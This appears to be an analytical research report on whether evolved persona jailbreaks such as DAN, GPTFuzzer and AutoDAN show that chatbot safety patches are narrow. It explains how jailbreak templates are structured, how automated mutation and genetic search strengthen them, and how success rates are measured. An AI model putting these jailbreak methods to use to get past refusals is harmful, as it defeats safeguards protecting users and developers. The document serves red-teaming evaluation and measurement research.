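# Mutated persona jailbreaks as evidence that safety patches are narrow

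## Persona jailbreaks, patches and automated mutation

A persona jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request it would normally refuse by telling it to play a character who has no rules. The best-known example is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which users of OpenAI's ChatGPT began sharing in December 2022. These prompts tend to stop working after a while, and users usually assume that the developer has patched them. In 2023 researchers built programs that automatically alter such prompts and keep the versions that work. The programs did well even against a model that refused most of the original prompts. This suggests that safety patches are narrow, stopping a particular wording but leaving the trick behind it usable, though it is not clear that this conclusion follows.

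A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it will continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it examples of good replies, including some refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Many developers also use separate filters to check the model's inputs and outputs. As a result, ChatGPT politely refused when Fortune (2023) asked it how to pick a lock. Training, rather than a rule in the code, makes the model likely to refuse inputs that resemble those the developer had in mind, and a jailbreak is an input on which that tendency fails.

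### What a persona template contains

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) divides a jailbreak prompt into a question, which is the harmful request, and a template, which is the text wrapped around it. A good template works on many questions, so people share it, which also makes it easy for a developer to find.

A persona template usually has four parts. The user assigns the model a character, such as a rival AI system, a villain explaining his plan, or ChatGPT itself in an invented special mode. The user then states that the ordinary rules do not apply to this character. Often the user also specifies the format of the answer, such as a label before the character's reply, or two replies side by side, one from the normal assistant and one from the character. The last part is a slot for the question. The persona strategy, common to all these templates, is to get the model to answer as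 someone other than its usual assistant. A template's surface form is its names, wording, order and length.

Real templates, however, can combine a persona with other techniques. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped them by how few edits turn one prompt into another. The prompts in the family that contains the original DAN do little more than assign the character and insist repeatedly that the rules do not apply to it. They average 426 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). A later family averages 934 tokens and adds an order to disregard earlier instructions, a claim that a developer mode is on, a pretext about the model's out-of-date knowledge, and a demand that the model make up an answer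 if it has none. If a template like that works, the persona may not be the reason.

Shen and colleagues also found that most jailbreak prompts are close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, in which people ask ChatGPT to play a character. So a developer can't simply ban role play. Any patch has to distinguish characters designed to break rules from harmless ones, such as a pirate or a job interviewer, and a patch that also blocks harmless characters makes the product worse for legitimate users.

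### DAN and its successors

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Know Your Meme dates the first guide to DAN to a Reddit post of 15 December by the user Seabout, but Business Insider credits DAN to another Reddit user, walkerspider, an electrical engineering student who got the idea from watching others make "evil" versions of the chatbot. ChatGPT would normally decline to give an opinion of Adolf Hitler, but it gave one when a student had it answer as DAN, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023).

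Users numbered the versions and had reached DAN 5.0 and beyond by February 2023. The changes between versions were mostly small. Kotaku Australia (2023) reported that users altered how many points the character held (the prompts call these "tokens", but they aren't units of text), how many it lost for breaking character, and which of OpenAI's rules it should break. CNBC's *ChatGPT’s ‘jailbreak’ tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* described a version that threatened the model with death if it did not comply. These changes kept the character and the suspension of its rules, so people were already mutating persona templates by hand months before anyone automated the process. Shen and colleagues traced one Discord account that refined and shared 36 jailbreak prompts over 250 days.

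Users tended to blame each failure on countermeasures by OpenAI. When DAN 5.0 became less effective, its author wrote in an update quoted by Futurism's *DAN vs ChatGPT* that it "may have been nerfed, possibly directly by OpenAI". The author admitted to not having confirmed this. By then, DAN 6.0 and 7.0 were already in circulation.

The inference was reasonable, because the prompts were public, the press was writing about them, and developers do make such fixes. Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots* defines a patch as a quick fix of this kind. But one failure is weak evidence of a patch. CNBC noted that the DAN prompt did not always work even when it was current. Chat models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed in one conversation and fail in the next. A template can also stop working because the developer retrained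 the model for an unrelated purpose. It is therefore safer to use "patch" broadly, for any change to a model or its filters after which a known template works less often, whether or not the developer aimed at that template.

The stronger claim, that the patches are shallow, also dates from the period of hand-written prompts. A post from the newsletter *The Road to AI We Can Trust*, which Communications of the ACM republished, predicted that OpenAI would fix an embarrassing output after it became public and that people would soon find others, "because the patches are invariably superficial". Its evidence was a series of individual conversations.

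### What developers disclosed

OpenAI said publicly that its models were improving but disclosed very little about how. Yu and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed better refusal behaviour in the release notes for its June 2023 update of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's underlying model, but gave no specifics. For an explanation, they could only point to technical reports from OpenAI and Meta, which suggest that fine-tuning a model to respond safely to adversarial templates makes it more robust. Shen and colleagues likewise inferred an "undisclosed safeguard" in the November 2023 version from how the model responded to known jailbreak prompts.

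This silence matters because a developer can stop a known template in different ways. It can blacklist the text, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, describe as an option for OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure. It can also fine-tune the model on a collection of known templates, install a classifier that looks for jailbreaks in general, or improve refusals across the board without targeting DAN specifically. A blacklist would probably miss a reworded copy, but the other methods might not. An outsider who sees only that the old template now fails cannot tell which method the developer chose.

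### Fuzzing and genetic algorithms

Two older techniques supplied the machinery for automating the search.

Fuzzing, which Barton Miller and colleagues introduced in 1990, is a way of finding bugs in software. The tester picks one of a set of starting inputs, called seeds, alters it, and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes or does something it has not done before, the tester saves the altered input and may alter it again later. Repeating this many thousands of times finds faults that nobody would have thought to look for. In black-box fuzzing, the tester can see only the program's inputs and outputs, not its code. Anyone attacking a commercial chat model is in the same position, but while a crash is easy to recognize, somebody has to decide whether a chat model's reply counts as a failure.

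A genetic algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each a fitness score for how well it does the job. In each round it selects parents, favouring high scorers. It then combines pieces of two parents to make offspring (crossover) and makes small random changes to some of them (mutation). The offspring join or replace the old population, and the process repeats until a candidate is good enough or the rounds run out. Without variety in the population, the search settles early on a mediocre solution.

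### GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN

GPTFuzzer, which Yu and colleagues published in September 2023, applies fuzzing to jailbreak templates. It starts with a pool of 77 human-written templates that circulated online, each with a slot for any question. The collection goes beyond DAN to include story scenes and dialogues. In each round, the program picks a template from the pool and has ChatGPT mutate it in one of five ways, such as rephrasing it or merging it with another template. It then puts a harmful question in the slot and sends the result to the target model. The program adds the new template to the pool if the reply counts as a success and discards it otherwise. None of this requires access to the target model's internals.

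AutoDAN, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, appeared in October 2023 and uses a genetic algorithm. Its name stands for automatically generating prompts like those of the DAN series. It starts from a single handcrafted DAN prompt, which GPT-4 rewrites to make a varied first population. From there the program swaps sentences between prompts, replaces words with near-synonyms that have appeared in better-scoring prompts, and occasionally has GPT-4 revise a whole prompt again. The fitness of a prompt *J* for a question *Q* is

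S(J) = log P(r₁, …, rₖ | J, Q),

where r₁ to rₖ are the tokens of a compliant opening, roughly "Sure, here is how to" followed by the request. A prompt scores well if it makes the target likely to begin that way. The highest scorers pass unchanged into the next round. The search ends when the target's reply contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, or after 100 rounds.

Computing that score requires the target's internal probabilities, so Liu and colleagues ran the search on openly available models and then tried the resulting prompts on OpenAI's models. They also evolved a separate prompt for each of 520 harmful requests, whereas GPTFuzzer, in its main experiments, searches for one template that works on many questions. On Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer or operator can place before a conversation), the original DAN prompt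 from which the search started succeeded on 2.3% of requests, and the better version of AutoDAN succeeded on 60.8%.

Zhu and colleagues gave the name AutoDAN, also in October 2023, to a different method that uses no human-written seed. It adds text after the harmful request, one token at a time from left to right, using the gradients of an open model to find tokens that make compliance more likely while keeping the text readable. Some of its output resembles strategies that people had already invented. But because the method doesn't start from an existing template, it can't show whether a variant of a blocked template still works. Science News Explores uses the name for this method. From here on, AutoDAN refers to the genetic algorithm of Liu and colleagues.

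### How researchers count a success

Both programs are known for their high attack success rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful questions that get a harmful answer. It means little without knowing how many attempts were allowed per question and who or what decided whether an answer was harmful.

In Yu and colleagues' baseline, the success rate rose with the number of templates tried on each question. They put 100 questions to Llama-2-7B-Chat using the 77 human-written templates. The best single template succeeded on 20 questions. When a question counted as broken if any template worked, the best five templates together succeeded on 47 questions, and all 77 succeeded on 54.

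The judge is the person, keyword list or classifier that decides whether a reply counts as a success. Yu and colleagues labelled thousands of replies by hand and trained a small classifier on the labels. A model sometimes plays the character but withholds the harmful content, for example by talking like a hacker while recommending ethical hacking. Yu and colleagues count that as a refusal, but they count harmful instructions with a warning attached as a success. AutoDAN's basic judge is the same list of refusal phrases it uses to decide when to stop searching. This list can mark a harmful answer as a refusal because the answer ends by calling the act illegal, and it can mark rambling nonsense as a success, so Liu and colleagues added a second check by GPT-4. Shen and colleagues are stricter and don't count a reply that explains what a botnet is without giving steps to build one. Percentages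 from the three papers are therefore not directly comparable.

The query budget is the number of attempts a search may make on the target. In one experiment, GPTFuzzer had up to 500 queries for each question. In another, it had 50,000 queries in total and tried every new template on 100 questions, enough for 500 templates (this report's calculation). Someone pasting DAN 5.0 into ChatGPT in February 2023 had far fewer tries.

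Yu and colleagues motivate their program with one small example. A template that worked on the March 2023 version of ChatGPT's model failed on the June update, but it worked on both versions after they added text to the beginning and left the rest unchanged. They concluded that fine-tuning can make a model resist a known template and still leave it vulnerable to variations. OpenAI may have trained against that template and little else. But it may instead have made the model somewhat harder to fool in general, and the extra text was enough to overcome that resistance. The added text may also have introduced a trick that the original lacked. The variant's success doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

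## The argument from successful variants to a narrow patch

Yu and colleagues ask, "Is an LLM secure against a jailbreak template after undergoing finetuning?" They answer no, based on a small example in which a template that had failed on the June 2023 model worked again after text was added at the beginning. They conclude that testers need a program to produce variations in bulk. One of GPTFuzzer's five mutation operators, Expand, automates the same edit by having ChatGPT write three sentences to go at the beginning of a template.

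A single revived template is weak evidence. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the same work, shows a template that stops working in June but leaves out the revival. Yu and colleagues have better evidence from Llama-2-7B-Chat, on which 47 of the 77 human-written templates failed on all 100 questions. They ran GPTFuzzer with only those 47 as seeds, on the 46 questions for which no human-written template had worked. It found a working variant for 21 of these questions, within 500 queries each. They suggest that the seeds had failed either because they were too weak for this model or because Meta had fine-tuned it against them, and that in both cases the seeds still contained basic jailbreaking techniques that mutation could strengthen.

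If Meta did train against those seeds, the training stopped the templates but left the technique inside them usable, which would make the patch narrow. The narrow-patch argument doesn't apply if the seeds were merely weak, because then there was no patch.

### Exact string, wording and strategy

Software security offers clearer examples of the same problem. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) defines an incomplete patch as one that does not correctly and comprehensively fix the root cause of a flaw. A quarter of the zero-days (flaws exploited before a fix exists) detected in 2020 were closely related to publicly known flaws. Stone (2022), from the same team, describes bugs in Windows and Chromium where developers blocked the route a demonstration attack took through the code but left the underlying fault, which attackers then triggered by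 another route.

A patch against a persona template can have one of three breadths. The narrowest patch stops only the exact text that people posted. A blacklist of known text works this way, and changing one letter might defeat it. A broader patch covers the wording, so it also stops copies with typos, synonyms, reordered sentences or a light paraphrase, but a new story with a new character gets past it. The broadest covers the strategy and stops harmful questions put to any character who is free of the rules, whatever the character's name or the story.

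Chat models differ from the software in Stone's cases, where an engineer can read the code and find the fault. No line of code makes a chat model obey DAN, so nobody can tell how broad a patch is by reading code. Testers have to try variants and count how many still work.

### Coverage

Coverage is the quantity they need to estimate. Let M be the patched model, let D be a stated procedure for producing variants of a strategy, and let Q be a set of harmful questions. Draw a variant v from D and a question q from Q, put the question in the variant's slot, and send the result to the model once. Then

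C(M, D) = P(M refuses v(q)).

Coverage is one minus the attack success rate for a single attempt. A patch is narrow if it blocks the seed but has low coverage when D produces variants of the seed's strategy.

The definition follows a point about attack success rates from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). A success rate estimates a probability, and that probability is undefined until somebody states what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker has, and what resources and information the attacker works with. Coverage is likewise undefined without these details and D.

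The choice of D can completely change a patch's coverage. Suppose a patch detects only the name "DAN". If nine in ten variants from one procedure keep the name, coverage is at least 90%. If another procedure always renames the character, the same patch has 0% coverage.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, give a real example, though it involves changes of tense rather than persona. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They allowed 20 attempts per request and counted the attack as successful if GPT-4 judged any reply to be a jailbreak. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the past-tense versions succeeded for 53% of requests, compared with 0% for the direct requests and 5% for future-tense versions. A tester who tried only the future tense would have concluded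 that changing a request's tense rarely gets past Claude's refusals.

A search such as GPTFuzzer produces a particularly misleading distribution of variants because it discards the ones that fail. The patch's coverage of the remaining variants is therefore low almost by construction. These variants show that the patch has holes, but a tester also has to count the discarded ones to learn how common the holes are.

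Even with a sensible D, a refusal may not be due to the patch, because the variant may be a bad jailbreak. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that compares incoming prompts with a store of known jailbreaks. In one test, GPT-4o-mini swapped synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts for up to 20 rounds to make them look unfamiliar. This got 232 prompts past the comparison, but only 20 (1.4% of the 1,440) led to a harmful answer, compared with 4.9% of the unaltered prompts. The paper suggests that the rewording may have weakened whatever made the prompts work.

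The remedy is to run each variant on the model from before the patch, M₀, and count only those that succeed there:

C*(M, D) = P(M refuses v(q), given that M₀ answers it).

This was possible for ChatGPT's model because OpenAI promised, in a July 2023 addition to *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), to keep the March version available to developers until at least June 2024.

A model can also reach 100% coverage by refusing everything. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests, with refusals making up 5% of the training examples. The success rate of past-tense rewording fell from 74% to 0%, but the model's refusal rate for harmless requests on similar topics rose from 3% to 22%. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of repeated fixes in open-source software, recommends that vendors confirm that the known attack fails, that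 normal functions still work and that the fix adds no new flaws. For a persona patch, the normal function to check is harmless role play.

### The four premises

With these terms, the argument from successful variants runs as follows.

1. The seed used to work on the model, and a patch blocked it.
2. The variant uses the same persona strategy as the seed.
3. Variants succeed too often for the patch to be a broad but imperfect defence.
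4. The persona, and not some other part of the template, is what gets the variant through.

Therefore the patch covered surface forms and left the persona strategy open.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation. Each premise rules out another explanation for why a variant works when its seed does not, though the premises together don't prove that the patch is narrow. Experiments can distinguish a narrow patch from the other explanations because each implies different results.

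### If no patch blocked the seed

The seed may never have worked on the target, as with some of the 47 failed templates on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In that case, mutation has turned a weak prompt into a strong one. If this rival explanation is right, the seed should also fail on earlier versions of the model, and mutation should improve templates that never circulated about as much as it improves famous ones.

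Alternatively, the seed may have worked at first and stopped working because the whole model improved. OpenAI described its new versions as attempts to improve many things at once, including refusals, instruction following and factual accuracy. Such an improvement would still be a patch in the broad sense, but not one aimed at DAN. It should also make the model refuse harmful questions more often when they come without a template, and weaken unpublished templates as much as public ones, whereas a patch on surface forms should leave plain questions unaffected and weaken templates that resemble those in circulation.

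Shen and colleagues put 390 questions that OpenAI's policies forbid to three 2023 versions of ChatGPT's model, both plainly and inside 55 prompts from the 11 largest jailbreak families. Between the March and November versions, the share of plain questions that the model answered barely changed, from 41.0% to 41.6%, while the average for the jailbreak prompts fell from 68.5% to 10.3%. When they put a harmless arithmetic problem into the prompts that had stopped working, the November version refused that too. A safeguard that reacts to the template and depends little on the question would produce this pattern, whereas a general improvement in judging harmful requests would not.

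But that drop came after June. Yu and colleagues' example compares the March and June versions, and between those two the average in Shen and colleagues' test fell only from 68.5% to 67.1%, although Yu and colleagues found that most of their own templates became less effective over the same update. The drop that looks most like a patch on templates therefore came after the update that motivated GPTFuzzer.

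### If the variant uses a different strategy

A mutation can add a technique that the seed lacked. Text placed before a template might add a fictional frame or a claim of authority, and merging the seed with another template might bring in that template's technique. The variant could then succeed because of the added technique, even if the patch covers the persona strategy well.

On this account, the added material should work about as well without the persona as with it, and edits that change only names, order and phrasing should fail. If the patch is narrow, those superficial edits should be enough. Yu and colleagues lend the premise some support when they list as a limitation of their program that its templates often share expressions or structures with the seeds and seldom contain a new pattern of attack. But they don't give a count, and a template that closely resembles its parent can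 still contain an extra sentence that makes the attack work.

It can be hard to say what stays the same when a prompt is reworded. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's result, putting a request in the past tense changes more than the wording, because a question about how people once did something is also a request for history. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations for why the future tense worked less well. Training data may contain more harmful requests phrased as future or hypothetical events, in which case the refusals depend on familiar phrasing. Or the model may treat questions about the past as more benign, in which case it is responding to a difference in meaning, though badly. Persona variants raise the same difficulty whenever a mutation changes the story as well as the words.

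### If something other than the persona gets through

A jailbreak variant may keep the persona but succeed for another reason. Its template may also fix the format of the reply, hide the question in a long text or tell the model how to begin. One test is to replace the character with the ordinary assistant and leave the rest of the template unchanged. The success rate should change little if these other features are responsible, but fall sharply if the variant works because the patch failed to block the persona strategy.

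The model may also answer the question without a jailbreak prompt. After the November version had disabled the known prompts, Shen and colleagues reworded them without a guided search like GPTFuzzer's. They translated the prompts into Chinese and back, had a language model paraphrase them, or added random typos. Average success rose from 10.3% to between 26.9% and 38.8%, depending on the method, and was highest with typos in 5% of the words. This rise is what we would expect if the patch targeted the exact string or the wording, and it is probably the clearest early evidence of such a patch.

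This result is much weaker evidence that the persona strategy survived. The same model answered 41.6% of the questions with no template, so the average reworded prompt did slightly worse than no jailbreak (this report's comparison, based on the paper's figures). Perhaps the rewording only hid the template from a filter, and the model then answered the questions it would have answered anyway. That can't fully explain the best prompts, since the best one with typos in 10% of its words reached 85.7%, about twice the rate without a template. Still, any estimate of the persona's effect has to subtract the rate at which the model answers without it.

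### Two models that both look broken

The finding that variants of a blocked template still work is also consistent with a broad defence that has a few holes. Suppose developers have patched two models against the same seed. Model A refuses 50% of the variants generated by a fixed procedure, and model B refuses 99.5%. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a model that refuses a share C of variants will fail to refuse at least once in K attempts with probability 1 − Cᴷ.

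| Attempts | Chance of breaking A | Chance of breaking B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 4.9% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 39.4% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 91.8% |

All figures in the table are this report's calculations. In one of its experiments, GPTFuzzer had a limit of 500 attempts per question. With that many attempts, a tester will almost certainly break A and will break B about 92% of the time, so both models look broken even though only A has a narrow patch. On average, a tester needs two attempts to break A and 200 to break B.

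Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in a published comparison where one jailbreak method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The higher score was based on 392 sampled replies per request, and the lower score on one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try succeeds at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

Model B is not secure, however, because an attacker with a program and 500 queries will usually get an answer out of it. So the right answer to Yu and colleagues' question about security can be "no" even if the developer's patch is broad. Concluding that the patch is narrow is a stronger claim, which requires a per-attempt success rate for variants that nobody selected. The first few variants should often work if the patch is narrow, whereas if it is broad and leaky, single attempts should rarely work and success should build up slowly as the number of queries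 grows. The per-attempt rates behind GPTFuzzer's and AutoDAN's results therefore matter more to this argument than their headline figures.

Mistakes by the judge make B look worse still. If a judge correctly recognizes a share t of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, and the true success rate is a, then, as Chouldechova and colleagues show, the expected measured rate is

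ta + f(1 − a).

If the judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 1% of refusals, B's measured failure rate is about 1.5%, three times the true rate. Over 500 attempts, that judge would have a 99.3% chance of wrongly flagging at least one response from a model that refused everything (this report's calculation). False alarms barely change the results for A.

Real attempts are neither equally strong nor independent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula for prompts of different strengths. If prompt i has probability pᵢ of producing the bad behaviour, the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one try is

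1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

They found that much of the risk often comes from the few prompts most likely to succeed. If 499 of 500 variants never work and one works nine times in ten, coverage is 99.8%, yet a tester who tries each variant once breaks the model 90% of the time (this report's calculation). The tester can then reuse the strong variant on other questions and report a success rate of around 90% for the best template. A high score for the best template therefore doesn't show that coverage is low, even when the tester uses that template only once per question.

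Repeated attempts can also succeed less often than the simple formula predicts. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test on GPT-4o, past-tense rewording succeeded on 57% of requests at the first attempt and on 88% within 20. Independent attempts with a 57% chance each would have reached practically 100% (this report's calculation). Some requests evidently resist every rewording, so the success rate for one attempt can't be reliably inferred from the rate over many. But the 57% was measured directly from single attempts without a search, and it is far too high for a defence like B's, at least against past-tense rewording.

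## Whether the seed templates had really been patched

The narrow-patch argument depends on a seed having worked on a model and then stopped working after a patch. Checking this requires the seed's success rate on two versions of the same model, measured with the same questions and the same judge. Such measurements exist for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, but there is much less evidence for the open models that GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN attacked.

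### GPT-3.5 between March and June 2023

In an appendix to the GPTFuzzer paper, Yu and colleagues put 100 harmful questions into each of their 77 human-written templates and sent the results to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5. (The paper gives the June version's name as both gpt-3.5-turbo-0631 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613.) The average number of templates that worked on each question fell from 51.55 on the March version to 22.38 on the June version. The average success rate of a template therefore fell from 66.9% to 29.1% (this report's calculation).

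Seven templates lost more than 90 percentage points, going from working on nearly every question to working on almost none. Nine templates did better in June, most only slightly. The seven largest drops account for less than a quarter of the total decline, and the remaining 61 templates lost at least 36 points on average (this report's calculations).

A blacklist of known prompts would not produce this pattern, because it would stop the listed templates and leave the others alone. OpenAI may have trained against the seven specifically. The wider decline looks more like the general improvement in refusals that OpenAI claimed for the update, or a side effect of training on some jailbreak prompts that weakened others too. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, since all 77 templates had circulated online and the appendix has no results for unpublished templates or plain questions.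 But if training on some templates did weaken the rest, the patch already covered more than the exact text of the prompts.

The update barely lowered the highest success rate of any single template, which was 100 out of 100 questions in March and 99 in June. The best five together got harmful answers to every question from both versions. Anyone who wanted harmful answers from the June version could have copied a template from a website. Yu and colleagues ran their main search for a template that works on many questions against Llama-2-7B-Chat because human-written templates already scored close to 100% on ChatGPT and on Vicuna-7B, an open model trained on ChatGPT's output. GPTFuzzer's high scores against ChatGPT are therefore poor evidence that the patch was narrow. The June update weakened many persona templates, but some still worked without mutation.

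The argument might still hold for the seven templates that collapsed. The direct test would start a search from those seven alone and check whether superficial changes made them work again on the June version. Yu and colleagues report no such test. The closest they report is a successful search on ChatGPT that started only from the three templates that had failed on every question. But three templates had also failed on every question in March. If they are the same three, the June update can't have blocked them, because they weren't working before it. If they aren't, at least one template that had worked in March failed completely in June, and the seeds could have included one of the seven.

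Shen and colleagues also tested these two versions using their own prompts and questions. The table shows the average success rate in each study. The percentages for the 77 templates are this report's calculations.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | 77 templates, 100 questions | 55 prompts, 390 questions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 66.9% | 68.5% |
| June 2023 | 29.1% | 67.1% |
| November 2023 | not tested | 10.3% |

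The studies agree closely about March but are 38 points apart on June. The June gap may come from the questions they used. Shen and colleagues' questions cover 13 areas of OpenAI's usage policy, including legal opinions and political lobbying, two of the areas where the models they tested complied most often. Yu and colleagues' questions are more often about crime and cruelty, such as how to rob a bank or track a spouse's phone. If the June update mainly made GPT-3.5 refuse more questions about crime, it would have lowered the success rate much more on Yu and colleagues' questions, and the June decline would have had more to do with the questions than with the templates. This is only a guess, but running both sets of templates on both sets of questions would test it.

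### Llama-2 and its successors

GPTFuzzer's results are more impressive on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the best human-written template worked on only 20% of questions and 47 of the 77 templates never worked. An average of 0.96 templates worked per question, compared with 57.07 on Vicuna-7B.

It isn't clear that Meta trained Llama-2 against these templates. When Yu and colleagues report the baseline, they credit safety-focused reinforcement learning from human feedback for the model's resistance, and that training need not have involved jailbreak templates. They later suggest that the model may have been fine-tuned against the seeds, but only as one of two possibilities.

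The templates may also have been a poor match for the model, since people had shared them mainly for use on ChatGPT. Yu and colleagues cite the website JailbreakChat when they describe their collection, and Shen and colleagues explain that the site's users voted on how well each prompt worked on ChatGPT. Prompts chosen because they work on one company's model may well do worse on another's, even if nobody has patched the second model. Vicuna's vulnerability is only weak evidence against this, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output.

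Llama-2-7B-Chat also has no good earlier version for comparison. The base model from which Meta made it is a poor choice because, as Liu and colleagues point out in the AutoDAN paper, people can get harmful output from an unaligned base model by prompting it directly. If a template succeeded on that model, the question would probably have worked without it.

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers some later, indirect evidence. It put 160 questions to nine models, both plainly and inside the three prompts with the most votes on JailbreakChat. One prompt, AIM, has the model play Niccolò Machiavelli in a story, and the other two tell it to act as if it were in an invented developer mode. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 31% of the plain questions, many of which were fairly mild, but only 13% to 20% of the same questions inside a template. So the templates made this model more likely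 to refuse. Training against jailbreak prompts would have this effect, and the result is probably the best available sign that Meta did such training. However, a model without it might also refuse more often when a question comes with a long passage about ignoring the rules.

The effect was much stronger in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Both answered 39% of the plain questions, but only 0% to 2% of the questions inside each of the three templates. They answered more plain questions than Llama-2 did and fewer inside templates, which is hard to explain by a general increase in caution. Chu and colleagues suggest that these models have internal rules for detecting and rejecting well-known, unvarying prompts. They have no inside knowledge of Meta's training, but their suggestion fits the figures. If they are right, premise 1 is better supported for Llama 3 than for the Llama-2 model that GPTFuzzer and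 AutoDAN attacked.

Other developers evidently did much less about the same templates. AIM had been public since 2023, yet it worked on all 160 questions on DeepSeek-V3, the newest model in the test. A mutated version of AIM that worked on DeepSeek-V3 would not be evidence that patches are narrow, because the original still works there.

### AutoDAN's DAN prompt

AutoDAN started from one handcrafted DAN prompt, so premise 1 depends on whether developers had patched that prompt. Liu and colleagues tested the unaltered prompt on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests. The table shows two success rates for it, one based on their list of refusal phrases and the other on a GPT model's judgment, alongside the average success rate of Yu and colleagues' 77 templates on the same models.

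| Model | DAN, phrase list | DAN, second check | Average of 77 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 34.2% | 33.9% | 74.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 66.9% |

The averages in the last column are this report's calculations. The results for GPT-3.5 are surprising. Both papers tested the March version, but DAN succeeded on only about 2 of 520 requests, while the average template in the other collection worked on two-thirds of the questions and the best worked on all of them.

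Errors by the judges explain some of this. Many DAN prompts also ask for an answer from the normal assistant, and if that answer contains an apology, the phrase list can count the whole reply as a refusal. When Yu and colleagues tried a similar list on replies they had labelled by hand, it caught only 34% of the real successes. But the second check is less prone to this problem, and it raises DAN's score on GPT-3.5 only to 4.0%.

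The questions differ too. AdvBench covers cybercrime, threats and dangerous or illegal advice, while Yu and colleagues' 100 questions include how to ruin someone's self-confidence and how to make someone step in poo. DAN may also just be a weak template. A collection of 77 will contain some much stronger ones, and three of the 77 never worked even on the March version.

These explanations should also apply to the other models, but the gap there is much smaller. On Vicuna-7B, DAN's success rate was a little under half the average for the 77 templates. On Llama-2 it was above the average, though Liu and colleagues ran that model without a system prompt, which may have made it easier to break. On GPT-3.5, DAN reached only about 6% of the average, even by the more generous second check (this report's calculation). So GPT-3.5 seems to have been unusually resistant to this prompt.

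The most likely reason is that OpenAI had already acted against DAN. Liu and colleagues tested a version from 1 March 2023, less than three months after users began sharing DAN, and users were already complaining in February that DAN prompts had stopped working. This is still an inference from two papers with different methods. Testing the same prompt on a version from December 2022 would settle the matter, but Liu and colleagues tested no version older than the March one.

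If OpenAI had patched DAN by March, AutoDAN's results are better evidence for the narrow-patch argument than GPTFuzzer's results on ChatGPT. Prompts that AutoDAN had evolved on Llama-2 succeeded on 65.8% of requests when Liu and colleagues tried them on the March version of GPT-3.5. The original DAN succeeded on 0.4%, measured with the same phrase list.

But the search also works on prompts that developers had no particular reason to block. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced DAN with a prompt of similar length that told the model to behave as an assistant that responds to every query. Starting from that prompt, a simpler form of the search reached a 30.2% success rate on GPT-3.5, compared with 45.4% when it started from DAN. They don't report the replacement prompt's success rate before the search, so it's unclear how much the search improved it. Even so, the result suggests that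 a good part of AutoDAN's success comes from making weak prompts stronger, which would happen with or without a patch.

### Templates followed into 2024

The clearest case of a patch on GPT-3.5 is the version that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023. Until then, public prompts could keep working for months. Shen and colleagues found five that succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. On the November version, 39 of their 55 prompts had success rates below 10% (this report's calculation from the paper's percentage). The most effective prompt succeeded 47.7% of the time, not much above the 41.6% success rate with no template.

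Premise 1 holds here. The prompts had worked on earlier versions and stopped working on an identifiable later one, while the model's answers to plain questions hardly changed. In June, by contrast, the best template still worked on 99% of Yu and colleagues' questions. GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN both appeared before this safeguard existed, so the original experiments tested them on models for which there is less evidence of a patch. Their success rates can't be carried over to the November version.

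From January to August 2024, Chu and colleagues tested the three JailbreakChat prompts and other attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. They used the general model names, which OpenAI can redirect to a new version. On 16 February 2024, the GPT-3.5 name switched from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024. Nearly all the attacks became less effective at that point, and the human-written templates largely stopped working. GPTFuzzer's variants also became less effective, but they held up better.

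GPT-4 is a useful comparison because its name referred to the same June 2023 version throughout. Its results barely changed, apart from small declines for one of the developer-mode prompts and for requests encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. Templates evidently don't become less effective merely because they have been public for longer. The sharp fall on GPT-3.5 came with a new version, as one would expect if a change to the model caused it.

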